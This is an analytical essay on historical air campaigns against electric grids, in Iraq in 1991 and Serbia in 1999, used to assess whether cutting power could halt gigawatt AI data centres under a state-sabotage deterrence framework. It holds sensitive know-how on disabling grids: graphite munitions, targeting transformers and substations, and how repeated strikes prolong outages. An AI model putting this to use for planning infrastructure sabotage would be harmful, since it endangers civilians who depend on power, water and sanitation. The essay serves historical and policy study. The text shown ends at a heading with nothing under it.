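# Air attacks on electric grids in Iraq, Serbia, Ukraine and Iran, and what they imply for shutting down AI data centres

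## How power reaches a large facility and how damage is measured

Air forces have attacked electric grids, or planned to, since the Second World War, usually in the belief that a few strikes would stop a great deal of industry. Training large AI models also depends on electricity. It happens in data centres, buildings full of specialised chips, and companies have begun to group these buildings on single sites that draw about 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. If a state wanted to shut down a rival's site of this size, would cutting off its electricity work, and for how long?

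Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rival powers will deter one another from seeking a dangerous lead in AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Their ladder of escalation puts attacks on the power plants that feed data centres on the same rungs as attacks on the data centres themselves.

### From the power station to the user

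A power station's generators feed a transformer, which raises the voltage. High-voltage lines carry the power to a substation, where another transformer lowers the voltage, and local lines take it on to streets and buildings. The *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025) by NESO, the operator of Great Britain's electricity system, compares the high-voltage transmission network to motorways and the local distribution networks to main roads.

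Grids send large amounts of power at high voltage because less is lost that way. Power is voltage times current, and the energy lost in a wire rises with the square of the current. At ten times the voltage, the same power needs a tenth of the current and loses a hundredth as much energy. Sending a gigawatt at 400 kilovolts takes about 1,400 amperes in each of a circuit's three phases, compared with more than 50,000 at the 11 kilovolts that serves a neighbourhood. So a gigawatt campus that buys its power from the grid has to connect to the transmission network or something close to it.

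A large power transformer is an iron core with copper windings in a tank of oil, which insulates and cools it. Manufacturers usually build these transformers to order, so a lost one is slow to replace. But substations are also junctions, with spare transformers and switches that let operators route power around a failed item, by hand or automatically.

### Why supply and demand must match

A grid stores next to nothing. At every moment its stations have to produce what its users take, and the sign of a mismatch is frequency. Generators on an ordinary alternating-current network turn in step, at 50 cycles a second (50 hertz) in Europe and 60 in North America. When a station drops out, the other machines cover the gap out of the energy of their own rotation, and so they slow down. Frequency falls at a rate of

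ΔP × f ÷ 2E

where ΔP is the missing power, f the frequency and E the energy stored in all the turning machines. In a smallish 50-hertz system with 100 gigawatt-seconds of stored rotation, the loss of one gigawatt pulls the frequency down by a quarter of a hertz every second.

Reserves have to stop that fall. European rules require them to start responding within 2 seconds and to respond fully within 30 seconds, according to researchers at the German university FAU (2025). If reserves fall short, relays cut off blocks of customers to keep the rest supplied. If that comes too late, generators disconnect to protect themselves and the failure spreads. When operators can see a shortage coming hours ahead, they can take the gentler step of rationing power, through planned cuts by the hour or limits on industrial demand. Rationing requires choosing who goes without, and a priority user is one whom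 the authorities keep supplied while others are cut off.

Voltage has to stay within limits too. At about half past twelve on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), an expert panel's report published by ENTSO-E, Europe's association of transmission operators, attributes the blackout to a mixture of oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected one after another as the voltage rose. It does not list a wrecked power station among the causes. The collapse took about 90 seconds, and power was back in 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Although several first attempts failed, engineers restarted stations in isolated pockets, eight of them in Spain by mid-afternoon according to Power Peak Digest, and then joined the pockets together.

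### Three ways to lose supply, and four kinds of repair

Supply fails because stations produce too little, because the transmission network cannot carry what they produce, or because something breaks close to the user. Engineers have four remedies, whose speeds differ enormously:

- **Rerouting** sends power through lines and transformers that still work. An automatic switch does it in a moment; manual switching can take hours.
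- **Bypassing** puts a temporary connection around the broken item, typically in hours or days.
- **Patching** gets the broken item working with spares or parts from elsewhere, in days, weeks or sometimes months.
- **Replacing** means new equipment, which takes months, and for a power station or a large power transformer can take years.

A shortage of generation doesn't cut off any particular customer until the grid operator decides who will lose supply. Imports, reserve power plants and rationing shrink the shortage or spread it within hours, without any repairs. Repairs are slow, and new equipment still has to be connected after it arrives. The International Energy Agency (IEA), as reported in RBC-Ukraine's *МЭА рекомендует Украине установить прайс-кэпы на определенном уровне*, expected some of the quickest relief for Ukraine's 2026–27 winter to come from connecting generating equipment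 that was already in the country.

When transmission lines or substations are damaged, one region may have plenty of power while another has too little. The IEA's *Ukraine's energy security* (October 2025) warned that strikes were increasingly cutting well-supplied western regions off from the east, which was short of power, so imports might not reach the people who needed them. Early on, operators restore supply mostly by rerouting power, if a second path exists, while crews patch lines and substations. Patched equipment often needs further repair later. The IEA paper also noted that repurposed parts wear out faster, and that paperwork, incompatible equipment and funding gaps all slow the delivery of spares.

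Damage near a user can cut off all of that user's power without affecting anyone else. NESO's inquiry covered a case of this kind, an accidental fire at the North Hyde substation in west London. At 23:21 on 20 March 2025, one of the substation's three big transformers failed and caught fire. A standby transformer switched in automatically and nobody lost power. At 23:49, fire damage tripped a neighbouring transformer, which also disconnected the standby, and 71,655 customers lost power, including part of Heathrow Airport.

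About 42,000 customers had power back within an hour. Heathrow, which has three independent supply points, reconnected the affected part of its private network to the other two by 06:25, a little over six and a half hours after the loss. Its plans had allowed 10 to 12 hours. The distribution company's last households got power back at 12:24, on circuits from a different substation. The surviving standby transformer did not take up load again until the following night, and the fire brigade did not declare the fire over until 26 March. Outage duration, the time a given user spends without supply, was therefore a matter of hours, even though repair of the site had barely begun.

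Three data centres in the area also lost grid power, but NESO records that all three kept operating on backup generators. Heathrow closed, and the UK government's response to the inquiry, *NESO's North Hyde report*, notes that the effects on aviation lasted for days after the electricity returned. The disruption to a site's work can therefore be shorter or longer than the power cut itself.

### Five measures that reports confuse

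Accounts of attacks on grids mix several measures, often in one sentence.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity damaged | The stations hit, by what they could produce when intact | Whether the country needed them, and how soon they will return |
| Available capacity | What stations can produce now | Whether lines can carry it to a given place |
| Share of customers without power | Homes and firms dark at one moment | For how long; a flat and a steelworks each count once |
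| Hours of outage a day | Time that a typical user spends dark | Which users the cuts spare |
| Time to full repair | Time until the equipment is as it was | When users got their power back |

Published figures can blur these measures. The IEA's estimate that Ukraine lost 19 gigawatts of capacity in the first year of the war included plant that Russia had occupied as well as plant it had damaged or destroyed. An occupied station may be intact but unavailable for the rest of the war, while a damaged one may return in weeks. On 19 October 2026 President Zelensky, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine races to secure energy supplies ahead of winter*, said that overnight attacks had damaged more than ten facilities and cut power to at least 550,000 families. Neither figure measures how long the damage or the outages lasted. UA.News' *Analysts say Ukraine will face an electricity shortage this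 winter* (2026) reports that crews from the energy company DTEK reconnected nearly 8 million households in November, but does not specify whether a home that lost power five times counts once or five times.

Shortages are also measured by their size and duration. The Ukrainian think tank DiXi Group forecast that, with moderate weather and no major new damage, the shortfall in the 2026–27 winter would peak at 2.57 gigawatts, with some shortage in 8% of hours, or about 290 hours over five months. The peak figure alone would make the shortage seem much worse.

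A hypothetical example shows how national damage can differ from the loss of supply at a single site. Suppose a country's power stations can produce 20 gigawatts, and demand is 12 gigawatts for six hours each evening and below 10 the rest of the time. Over some weeks, an enemy destroys stations worth 10 gigawatts, half the country's capacity. The remaining stations still meet demand for eighteen hours a day, but in the evening the grid is 2 gigawatts short. The operator covers the shortfall by switching off households, which use 5 of the 12 gigawatts, in turns. Two homes in five are without power at any moment of the peak, and each home loses about 2.4 hours a night. A factory that draws 200 megawatts loses no power because it is a priority user.

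If a fire instead destroys the transformers at the substation that serves the factory, and every power station remains intact, the country loses no generating capacity. The national figures do not change because only one customer out of several million has lost power, but the factory stands idle for three weeks while crews bring in a spare transformer. Its priority status does not help, because the grid has no remaining route to deliver power to it.

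The first half of the example assumes that the stations are lost one by one, that the surviving stations are in the right places, and that the lines can carry the load. If 10 gigawatts had been lost within a minute, the grid's frequency would have collapsed and the factory would have lost power along with everyone else until the grid was restarted.

Those same assumptions divided American planners during the Second World War, as Griffith (1994) describes in *Attacking Electrical Power*. In 1941 the air staff put disrupting Germany's power system at the top of its list of targets. A later committee of analysts ranked it thirteenth, partly because they believed that the German grid could shift power quickly between regions and had 15 to 20 percent more capacity than it needed. The Allies never attacked the system methodically, so the war did not settle who was right. Griffith, a US Air Force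 officer, also reviewed the limited wars up to Iraq and concluded that cutting electricity had not changed what governments did and had done little to hamper armies. He made one exception, for war production in a long war against a self-sufficient country with little outside help. That exception is the part of his argument relevant to an AI campus, which has more in common with a war plant than with an army or a cabinet.

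### Why wartime figures need care

Both sides in a war have reasons to distort their damage figures. An attacker wants the campaign to look effective. A defender asking allies for equipment and air defence gains from stressing the damage, but may also hide it, since an accurate account of what still works would help the attacker choose the next target. Outsiders cannot easily correct for these distortions. *Ukraine’s Energy Security and the Coming Winter*, the IEA's September 2024 assessment, states that the authorities had restricted a significant portion of the country's energy data and that the assessment relied on public sources throughout.

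Some grid forecasts leave out effects of attacks, which is easy to miss when they are quoted. In Interfax-Ukraine's *Russian attacks could deepen power deficit to 5.67 GW*, DiXi's research director said the mildest scenario ignored the bottlenecks that arise when strikes hit the substations serving large cities, which was happening as he spoke. Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană* (2026) reports that the European operators' outlook for the same winter leaves out any new war damage to Ukraine's system. Both are estimates of how the grid would cope if the attacks stopped, or at least stopped hitting the network.

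Even in peacetime, finding out why a power system failed can take months. Within weeks of the Iberian blackout, FAU's researchers described a sudden loss of generation and a frequency that fell too steeply for reserves to catch. That was a fair summary of the early reports, but it missed the rise in voltage that the final report placed at the centre of the event. ENTSO-E's 49-member panel had to request data from others, and its final report came out just over ten months after its first meeting. Anyone counting damage to a power system under fire has less time and less data, so early wartime counts support only their narrowest reading. If a plant is listed only as "damaged", something struck it, but it may have kept running and nobody may have lost power.

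## Iraq, 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and on 17 January 1991 a US-led coalition began 43 days of bombing. Within the first few days it had shut down most of Iraq's large, modern grid. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from two inquiries. The US Air Force commissioned the first, the Gulf War Air Power Survey's *Operations and Effects and Effectiveness* (1993), from civilian analysts and officers under Eliot Cohen of Johns Hopkins University. The second is the International Study Team's *Health and Welfare in Iraq after the Gulf Crisis* (1991), by 87 researchers who toured Iraq six months after the ceasefire with funding from UNICEF, Oxfam and American foundations.

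The two sources overlap more than their separate origins suggest. Cohen's staff had no Iraqi records, so they relied on the team's site visits to work out what had happened at each power station. Griffith took his megawatt figures from the same visits. Much of the record therefore rests on ten days of inspections by a small group of engineers, who arrived unannounced and without government escorts but depended on station managers for the history of each site.

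### The grid and what the planners wanted

The International Study Team reported that 19 main stations supplied more than 99 percent of Iraq's electricity before the war. Six burned fuel to raise steam, eight ran gas turbines, and five were hydroelectric plants in the north. Installed capacity was about 9,500 megawatts. A 400-kilovolt network known as the supergrid moved large blocks of power between north, centre and south, and a denser 132-kilovolt network fed the cities and large refineries. Demand peaked in 1990 at 5,162 megawatts, 54 percent of capacity. Based on installed capacity alone, Iraq could have lost its three largest stations and still met that peak.

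According to the Gulf War Air Power Survey, American planners in January 1991 wanted to force all of Iraq abruptly onto back-up power, so that the leadership would find it harder to function and the computers behind the country's telephones and air defences might fail. They knew the Second World War debate over Germany's grid, but their aim was not to slow arms production. They also believed that making and storing chemical and biological weapons took a great deal of electricity, though nobody had measured how much. This was the part of the plan closest to shutting down a single power-hungry site.

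Some planners also hoped for a political effect. Brigadier General Buster Glosson, the chief air force target planner, thought that "putting the lights out in Baghdad" would show Iraqis that Saddam Hussein could not even keep the electricity on. His colleagues were divided. Some who had travelled in the region argued that Iraqis, many of whom still ploughed by hand, would hardly notice, while others replied that oil money had made city dwellers dependent on electric comforts. The planners all expected the government and the army to have generators, so they also attacked refineries and fuel stores, hoping to cut off the diesel supply.

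### Forty-three days

Griffith counts 215 sorties (single flights by single aircraft) against the grid, about 1 percent of the American total, citing the Pentagon's final report to Congress. The Gulf War Air Power Survey counts about 18 power stations and nine transformer stations struck, and also concludes that relatively few strikes were enough. Eleven of the stations came under attack in the first two days. At several stations, the first attack scattered metallic threads that short-circuited the lines. NATO later used a related weapon, graphite munitions, over Serbia.

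By the second night, aircrew reports and weather satellite data showed most cities in central and southern Iraq dark. Planners took longer to accept this. One of them, Lieutenant Colonel David Deptula, noted on 18 January that intelligence analysts feared the grid was coming back, and he seems not to have accepted until 23 January that at least half the system in the centre and south was down. The north went dark more gradually. Pilots still saw lit towns there, and the Mulla Abdullah gas-turbine station near Kirkuk kept generating at reduced output until 18 February.

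Some stations stopped without serious damage. The manager at Nasiriyah, an 840-megawatt station in the south, shut it down on 19 January because several of the substations it fed were out of action and he expected bombers. They attacked on 25 January and 5 February but did comparatively light damage. Other Iraqi engineers took their stations off the grid to protect the machinery from the grid's instability, or because they hoped an idle plant would not attract another raid. Bombing can shut down more capacity than it damages, and engineers can bring the undamaged part back quickly.

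Griffith writes that by the end Iraq could generate less than 300 megawatts, about 3 percent of its pre-war capacity. The International Study Team reported more narrowly that under 300 megawatts remained at the 16 stations its engineers inspected, which had held 93 percent of national capacity. The Gulf War Air Power Survey estimates that bombing damaged almost 88 percent of capacity or cut it off from the grid, and that the other 12 percent was in small plants that nobody attacked. Those plants could probably supply only their own neighbourhoods, because the equipment linking them to the rest of the country was gone. So 3 percent is a fair figure for what the big stations could send out, and 12 percent for what was still standing. The two figures don't fully agree, because the team attributes less than 1 percent of the country's power to plants outside the 19 main stations, but the difference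 hardly mattered to a user in Baghdad.

### Why the damage went further than the orders

President George H. W. Bush wanted to limit lasting harm to Iraq's economy. Air planners took this to mean that crews should disable the equipment connecting power stations to the grid and spare the boilers, turbines and generating halls, so that Iraq could recover quickly. But the Gulf War Air Power Survey found that crews had hit boilers and generating halls about as often as transformers and switchyards.

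They offer several reasons. The clearest statement of the restriction was a memo by Glosson, which some units did not receive until early February, after the heaviest attacks on electricity. Planners often let lower-level officers choose what to hit within a station, and those officers' training, which dated from the era of unguided bombs, had taught them to prefer large buildings. There also seem to have been no reconnaissance images of any station in central or northern Iraq before 21 January, so planners could not tell whether a station was out for a day or a year. They sent aircraft back to most stations, attacking them two to five times in all. Hartha, in Basra, was attacked thirteen times, the last on the day of the ceasefire, because planners feared that it could power the pumps supplying oil to Iraq's fire trenches in Kuwait.

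Planners wanted to limit lasting damage to Iraq's power stations, but they also wanted the stations to stay off until the war ended, and they did not know how long it would last. Damage that engineers could repair in a day or two would not keep a station off for that long. Beiji, Iraq's largest station, stopped generating on 17 January when aircraft dropped metallic threads on its lines. Workers were clearing the threads the next day when bombs damaged all six generating units, three of them severely.

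Human Rights Watch's *Objects Attacked* is much more critical. It cites General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, who said during the war that the coalition had never intended to destroy all of Iraq's electrical power and had left some working for the sake of civilians. Human Rights Watch estimates that Iraq ended the war with less than 5 percent of its generating capacity. In its July 1991 report, the Pentagon conceded that planners could not cut power to command posts and weapons factories without also cutting it to the public, because both drew on the same grid. Human Rights Watch objected that the report gave no sign that anyone had weighed the military gain against the harm to civilians.

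The Gulf War Air Power Survey accepts that crews probably did more damage than they needed to, but it defends the planners, who had assumed that Saddam Hussein would soon lose power after a defeat and that the coalition would then help a new government restore electricity. He stayed in power, and sanctions kept the help out. William Arkin of Greenpeace, the most persistent critic of the bombing of the grid, inspected many bombed sites and found no evidence that the coalition had damaged them on purpose to gain leverage over Iraq after the war. On this evidence, the extra damage seems to have come from confusion over a restriction that reached some units late and conflicted with their training and other instructions.

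### Getting the power back

On the day before the ceasefire, an Iraqi engineer, Thakir Ismail Qubaisi, expected it to take at least a year to restore full power to Baghdad, according to *Baghdad May Not Have Full Power for a Year*, a Reuters report in the Los Angeles Times. He also claimed that the raids had destroyed all ten of the city's substations, which Reuters could not confirm. Another early estimate was that the capital's main power station would take two years to repair.

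The record is patchy but good enough to follow. The International Study Team gives dates for individual stations. Human Rights Watch gives national percentages for the spring and early summer, which it took from a Harvard University group that toured Iraq from 28 April to 6 May and from an interview with Iraq's industry minister.

| 1991 | What had come back |
|---|---|
| End of February | Under 300 megawatts at 16 large stations; 3 to 4% of the pre-war national level |
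| By 18 March | Six units at Mulla Abdullah, about 20 megawatts each |
| By 13 April | Four of Beiji's six units, 220 megawatts each |
| 16 April | Supply to the northern governorate of Erbil, dark since 17 January |
| Around 1 May | 23% of the pre-war national level |
| Mid-June | Beiji's last two units, and the second of two units at Dhaura in Baghdad |
| End of June | About 20% of the pre-war national level, according to the minister |
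| Early September | About 3,500 megawatts nationally: 37% of installed capacity, 68% of the 1990 peak |

The minister's figure is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. By the end of June, the units back in service at Beiji, Dhaura and Mulla Abdullah alone could supply about 1,300 megawatts, which is 14 percent of installed capacity but 25 percent of the 1990 peak. Either he meant a share of installed capacity or he understated the figure, which the government had reason to do because it wanted sanctions lifted.

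In May, when national supply was about a quarter of its old level, a delegation of Arab American doctors found that most major cities had electricity for 18 to 20 hours a day. Karbala had power for only a few hours a day, and Najaf had none, so Najaf's main hospital ran its generator for three hours out of 24. In Erbil governorate, bombs hit a few lines and small transformers but no substations, but it went without power for 89 days because the stations that supplied it were elsewhere.

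Sanctions barred Iraq from importing parts, so engineers took parts from the worst-damaged machines to repair the least damaged. At the Samarra dam, they took the governor, the device that regulates a turbine's speed, out of one wrecked unit to restart another. In September, Musayyib, the second-largest station, had one of its four units working with parts from the others, and was still waiting for a turbine rotor sent to England for repair before the war. In Mosul, crews ran cables around a ruined switching station, but the city still had to ration power every day. About three-quarters of the country's transmission lines worked by September, but because of the damage, operators could not always get the available power to where it was needed.

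The International Study Team warned that the recovery would not last. The usable scrap had run out, much of the repair work fell below normal standards, and Iraq could not make the parts itself, so its engineers expected capacity to decline. But by mid-1992 Baghdad's main station was running at 90 percent of its pre-war capacity, and the city got through a very hot summer without a blackout, according to a Sunday Times report cited in the Gulf War Air Power Survey. The Survey treats the speed of this recovery as evidence that the bombing had not been excessive. However, the government gave Baghdad priority in reconstruction, so the capital is a poor guide to places like Basra, whose two stations could produce 45 of their former 1,000 megawatts in September 1991.

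A United Nations mission under Prince Sadruddin Aga Khan reported in July 1991 that a complete new generating system would cost $20 billion, plus 3 to 4 percent of that ($600 million to $800 million) each year for spares and maintenance, according to *Iraq Needs $20bn to Restore Power Generation System* (1991) in MEES, a Middle Eastern energy weekly. Estimates for all the bomb damage in Iraq ranged from the CIA's $30 billion to an Iraqi minister's $200 billion. Without a new generating system, Iraq's engineers had still restored supply to two-thirds of peak demand within about six months of the ceasefire.

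Iraq's large reserve probably explains much of this. It did not prevent the blackout, because stations in every region came under attack within days of each other. But afterwards Iraq, which had needed only 54 percent of its capacity, could do without nearly half its machines and use them for parts. A grid running close to its limit would have had fewer machines to strip for parts, and each unit still out of action would have prolonged the shortage. Even so, a gigawatt campus in September 1991 would have taken more than a quarter of the grid's 3,500 megawatts, and the government would have had to cut off many other users to keep it running.

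### Who still had electricity

Griffith saw some of the exceptions himself. Iraq held him as a prisoner of war in four Baghdad prisons until 4 March 1991, and his guards took him to several other places for interrogation. Most of these places had no power, but two did. One was an underground building of the Directorate of Military Intelligence, which the prisoners called the Bunker. He was there several times in his first two weeks of captivity, and its lights, heating, ventilation and kitchen never failed. The other was a regional headquarters of the Iraqi Intelligence Service, where the lights were on and an electric lift was working when he arrived late on the night of 31 January. The guards there switched on an outdoor generator when they needed it.

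Other prisoners' accounts in the Gulf War Air Power Survey describe less electricity. Bob Simon, a CBS correspondent whom Iraqi troops captured near the Kuwaiti border, remembered none in any of his prisons, including the intelligence service's headquarters. That may have been the building Griffith described, and a generator that ran only when the guards wanted it would explain both accounts. Major Rhonda Cornum, an army doctor whose helicopter Iraqi forces shot down on 27 February, saw no lights in Basra, and in Baghdad even the traffic lights were out. Surgeons in Baghdad could not operate on her at first because they had no power.

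Griffith thought his own experience suggested that Iraq's leaders were well insulated from the loss of the grid, though he acknowledged that two buildings were weak evidence. Cohen's staff on the Survey looked for hard evidence that the blackout had hampered the leadership or changed what Iraqis thought of the regime, and found none. The Pentagon's final report, however, had said that the early loss of power reduced Iraq's ability to respond to attack.

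The attacks on fuel also failed to do what the planners intended. They disabled more than 90 percent of Iraq's refining capacity, but the country held large stocks, and its dug-in army used little fuel and never ran seriously short. Civilian services did run short. About three-quarters of the water treatment plants had back-up generators, according to Human Rights Watch, and so did 192 of Baghdad's 252 sewage pumping stations. Many of these still stopped because they lacked diesel, spare parts or staff who could get to work. Generators ran only as long as someone supplied them with fuel, and the intelligence services evidently had priority over the waterworks.

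### Water, sewage and the death toll

The bombs killed relatively few civilians for a campaign of this size. Greenpeace put the total at 2,278. Contaminated water caused a larger toll afterwards. Iraq's cities depended on electric pumps to treat and distribute drinking water and to move sewage to treatment works. In March 1991 the World Health Organization estimated Baghdad's water supply at 5 percent of its pre-war level. Where the sewage pumps stopped, waste backed up into houses and streets, and much of it ended up in the rivers people were now drinking from. That summer the International Study Team tested water from 158 households and found coliform bacteria, a common sign of contamination, in 106 samples.

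The number of people who died as a result is disputed. The Harvard group visited hospitals and clinics and projected that at least 170,000 children under five would die over the following year, twice the earlier rate. The earlier rate it assumed looks high. It implies that about 85,000 children under five died in a normal year, or about 118 per 1,000 births, given a population of 18 million and a birth rate of 40 per 1,000. UNICEF's 1990 survey had put infant deaths, which account for most deaths under five, at 41 per 1,000 births.

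The International Study Team interviewed mothers in 9,034 households across all 18 governorates. It found that deaths of children under five had risen from 27.8 per 1,000 births in January to August 1990 to 104.4 in the same months of 1991. In its summary, the team described the new rate as "380 per cent greater", but its tables show 3.8 times the old rate, an increase of 280 percent. The comparison is based on about 54 deaths in the first period and 214 in the second. The difference implies about 37,000 extra child deaths when applied to all the births expected in Iraq over those eight months.

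The baseline is a problem here too, but this time it looks too low. The mothers' answers gave an infant mortality rate of 22.7 for 1990, little more than half of UNICEF's 41, perhaps because people leave out older deaths more often than recent ones. Against UNICEF's figure, the 1991 infant rate of 80 is roughly a doubling, which is still a very large rise in a single year.

Estimates for the whole population are higher. Arkin attributed 70,000 to 90,000 civilian deaths between April and December 1991 mainly to the lack of electricity for water and sewage. Beth Osborne Daponte of the US Census Bureau estimated that the war's indirect effects on health killed around 100,000 people, or 111,000 in the version that the Gulf War Air Power Survey cites. Arkin's figure came from a household survey too. Cohen's staff say it covered some 90,000 households, but Griffith identifies it as the team's survey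 of 9,034, so the larger number is probably a mistake.

Griffith thought that all these totals were well above the number of deaths caused by the loss of electricity. He objected that they came from interviews rather than hospital cases and did not account for the return of power by the summer. He also calculated that 70,000 deaths would give Iraq almost twenty times the death rate from dysentery and typhoid in Japan in 1944, when the two diseases killed about 4,600 people in a population of 13 million.

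These objections are weaker than they look. Household interviews are a standard way to measure child mortality, and they count children who die without reaching a hospital, which matters when hospitals have no power or medicine. The team's interviews covered deaths up to the end of August, so they already reflect any benefit from the electricity restored by then. The objection about ignoring repairs applies better to the Harvard forecast. Adding together the two diseases in the Japanese figures makes Iraq's rate about eleven times Japan's. The Japanese figure still covers only two infections, while the Iraqi figure covers every cause of death that war and shortage had made worse, including malnutrition.

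The International Study Team thought it nearly impossible to separate the bombing's effect on deaths from the effects of sanctions and of the uprisings that followed the war. Deaths rose most steeply in the north, where the uprisings had driven many people from their homes, but infant deaths in Baghdad, which had no uprising, also reached 2.6 times their earlier rate. Cohen's staff put much of the blame on Saddam Hussein, who refused the UN's terms for selling oil and so deprived Iraq of money for food and medicine. Arkin answered that "you can't separate neat and clean bombing from postwar deaths." The balance of causes probably shifted over the year. In the first weeks the pumps had no electricity. By September, the team's engineers found only one of the 18 water treatment plants they inspected working at full capacity, and they mainly blamed the lack of spare parts and chlorine.

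## Serbia, 1999

Griffith concluded in 1994 that cutting off electricity had not changed what governments did. Five years later NATO tried it against Yugoslavia, which by then consisted only of Serbia and Montenegro, and the government gave way. NATO began bombing on 24 March 1999 to make President Slobodan Milosevic end his repression of ethnic Albanians in Kosovo, a Serbian province, and admit a NATO-led force. He agreed to terms on 3 June, and the bombing stopped a week later, after 78 days.

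During the last six weeks of its bombing campaign, NATO blacked out most of Serbia several times. In early May it used graphite munitions, which do little lasting damage, and in late May it switched to conventional bombs. The same utility restored the same grid after both, so any difference in outage length should come mostly from the kind of damage.

### Why NATO started with a reversible weapon

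NATO left most of Serbia's grid alone until the fortieth day of its bombing campaign, although its opening strikes cut power to Pristina, the capital of Kosovo. The coalition in Iraq had attacked power stations from the first night. NATO's 19 member governments had hoped for a short war and disagreed about what to bomb. At a summit in Washington on 23 April they added military industry and the news media to the list of targets, as Human Rights Watch recounts. President Jacques Chirac of France still opposed using high explosive on Belgrade's power supply, because it would disable the system for some time. American planners and French officers looked for an option he would accept, and settled on a weapon that would cut the power for a few hours.

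A graphite munition scatters fine conductive threads over the outdoor equipment of a power station or substation, causing short circuits that shut it down. Most of the equipment survives, so power can return once crews clear the threads. Slate's *A Bomb That Drops Spools of Wire?* explained at the time that the United States used the weapon when it wanted to limit long-term damage to civilian infrastructure.

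NATO publicly gave military reasons for the attacks. Its spokesman, Jamie Shea, said it aimed to cut power to airports, headquarters and military communications, and had taken "every precaution" to ensure that hospitals had back-up generators, according to The Irish Times' *War Briefing*. Pentagon officials added that outages would divert fuel into generators and cause confusion when computers shut down suddenly, according to USIA (1999), the US government's information agency. But the Pentagon's spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, also told Serbs that such inconveniences would end when their government met NATO's demands. Shea said NATO now had "its finger on the light switch" and could turn off the power whenever it wanted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Despite Russian’s Visit, Clinton Firm on Kosovo*. A reversible attack suited that threat because NATO could repeat it or escalate.

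### Hours without power

On the night of 2 May, NATO aircraft attacked five transformer stations at once, and about 70 percent of the country went dark. The attack did no permanent damage, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch* (1999). Power was returning gradually the next day, the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported in *Yugoslavia* (1999).

The most often repeated repair times are about 15 hours to clear the threads after this attack and about four hours after each later one. They appear in Cole (2000), a *Warplanes* column on military aviation that cites no source for them. A couple of months later, William Arkin, who had inspected Iraq's bombed sites, published similar figures in more detail in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He wrote that some 500 workers cleared enough of the threads to restart the equipment within 15 hours of the first attack,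 and that the work took four hours after a similar attack on 8 May.

Arkin was in a good position to find out, because in August 1999 he and a colleague, Bogdan Ivanisevic, toured Serbia and Montenegro for Human Rights Watch, inspected well over 250 sites and met representatives of the utilities. His figures and Cole's may still share an origin, so they shouldn't count as two independent measurements. Arkin also gave the four-hour figure for a single attack, while Cole applied it to every later attack.

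A Yugoslav minister's appeal indirectly supports the claim that the graphite attacks cut power for hours rather than days. In the appeal, issued on 26 May and carried by Serbia Info (1999), he described damage to the power system but acknowledged that the grid had earlier collapsed completely a few times, only for short periods. This admission is good evidence because his government wanted the world to see a catastrophe and gained nothing from making it. The evidence for the exact figures of 15 and four is weaker.

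Those figures also measure how long crews took to restart the equipment, so an individual household may have waited more or less time. The threads had drifted into trees and onto the ground, and Cole reported that rising wind blew more of them onto the equipment, causing new short circuits until crews had removed them all. If Arkin was right that the two attacks were similar, the drop from 15 hours to four suggests that the crews had learned quickly.

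The military effect is harder to judge. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported NATO's claim that the outage on 2 May shut down army computers and air defences for a time, but it also quoted Pentagon planners who thought the air defence system was highly redundant and had decentralised to limit the effect of any single failure. The Yugoslav army had also prepared for decades to fight an enemy with a much stronger air force. It had built bunkers and duplicate communications, and had planned for interruptions like an outage of a few hours.

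### Days without power

On the night of 21 May, NATO bombed a power plant south of Belgrade, and parts of Serbia lost electricity. A news agency's photo caption, reproduced by Prishtina Insight, described this as the fourth major attack on electricity supplies since the war began. Some later histories date three nights of heavy strikes on the grid from 24 May, but The Irish Times was already reporting a third consecutive night of attacks on power stations by 23 May, the 61st day of the war. The newspaper said NATO would no longer say which weapons it was using, and suspected that NATO had switched from "soft bombs" to high explosive.

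Cole confirmed the change and explained that the Americans began destroying transformers because the Serbs had become so good at removing the threads. His explanation fits the repair times. By then, NATO's governments had also become more willing to accept lasting damage, after watching Yugoslav forces continue to drive Albanians out of Kosovo for two months.

The outages now lasted for days. *Lack of Water, Power Disrupt Life in Belgrade* (Los Angeles Times, 1999) describes people in a ten-storey block on the edge of the city filling containers from a municipal water truck on the evening of 24 May, after two and a half days without electricity or water. Belgrade's seven reservoirs held a few hours' supply. According to The Irish Times, only 40 percent of the city reportedly had water.

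| 1999 | Weapon | Extent of the blackout | What is known about its end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 May | Graphite | About 70% of Serbia | Crews restarted the equipment within about 15 hours |
| 8 May | Graphite | No reliable figure | About four hours |
| 21–24 May | Conventional | 70 to 80% of Serbia at the worst | Part of Belgrade still dark after two and a half days |
| 27–28 May | Conventional | Most of Belgrade, large parts of Serbia | Hospitals and bakeries in Belgrade back by noon |
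| Start of June | Conventional | Belgrade receiving about 6% of its normal supply | Still unresolved when Milosevic agreed to terms |

After the raids of 27–28 May, the utility Elektroprivreda Srbije (EPS) reported that NATO had hit two relay stations that carried electricity from the main power plants. The broadcaster Democracy Now! reported that EPS had restored power to hospitals, bakeries and other priority customers in the capital by noon. EPS could not have rebuilt the relay stations in a morning, so it must have routed the available power through lines that still worked and chosen who got it. Most of the city stayed dark, and an industrial user would have had to compete with the hospitals and bakeries for supply.

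Repeated attacks made recovery harder than any single one would have. In his appeal, the minister said engineers were working day and night but could not restore the system quickly, and warned that after further attacks they might not be able to restart it at all. Yugoslavia's UN mission had complained to the Security Council in its *Letter dated 25 May 1999* (1999) that NATO was systematically destroying the country's power grid. Both documents were wartime appeals for foreign support, so their gloomier claims deserve caution.

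The end of this phase is harder to date than its beginning. Cole claimed that the bombs knocked out 70 percent of civilian power "for weeks or months". For Belgrade, the evidence for June supports "weeks" at most, since the city was still receiving only a small fraction of its normal supply around ten days after the heavy raids began. Equipment could plausibly have stayed damaged for months, but the claim that seven in ten users were without power for that long is hard to reconcile with relief officials' worries that autumn about shortages in the coming winter.

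### What 70, 80 and 35 percent measured

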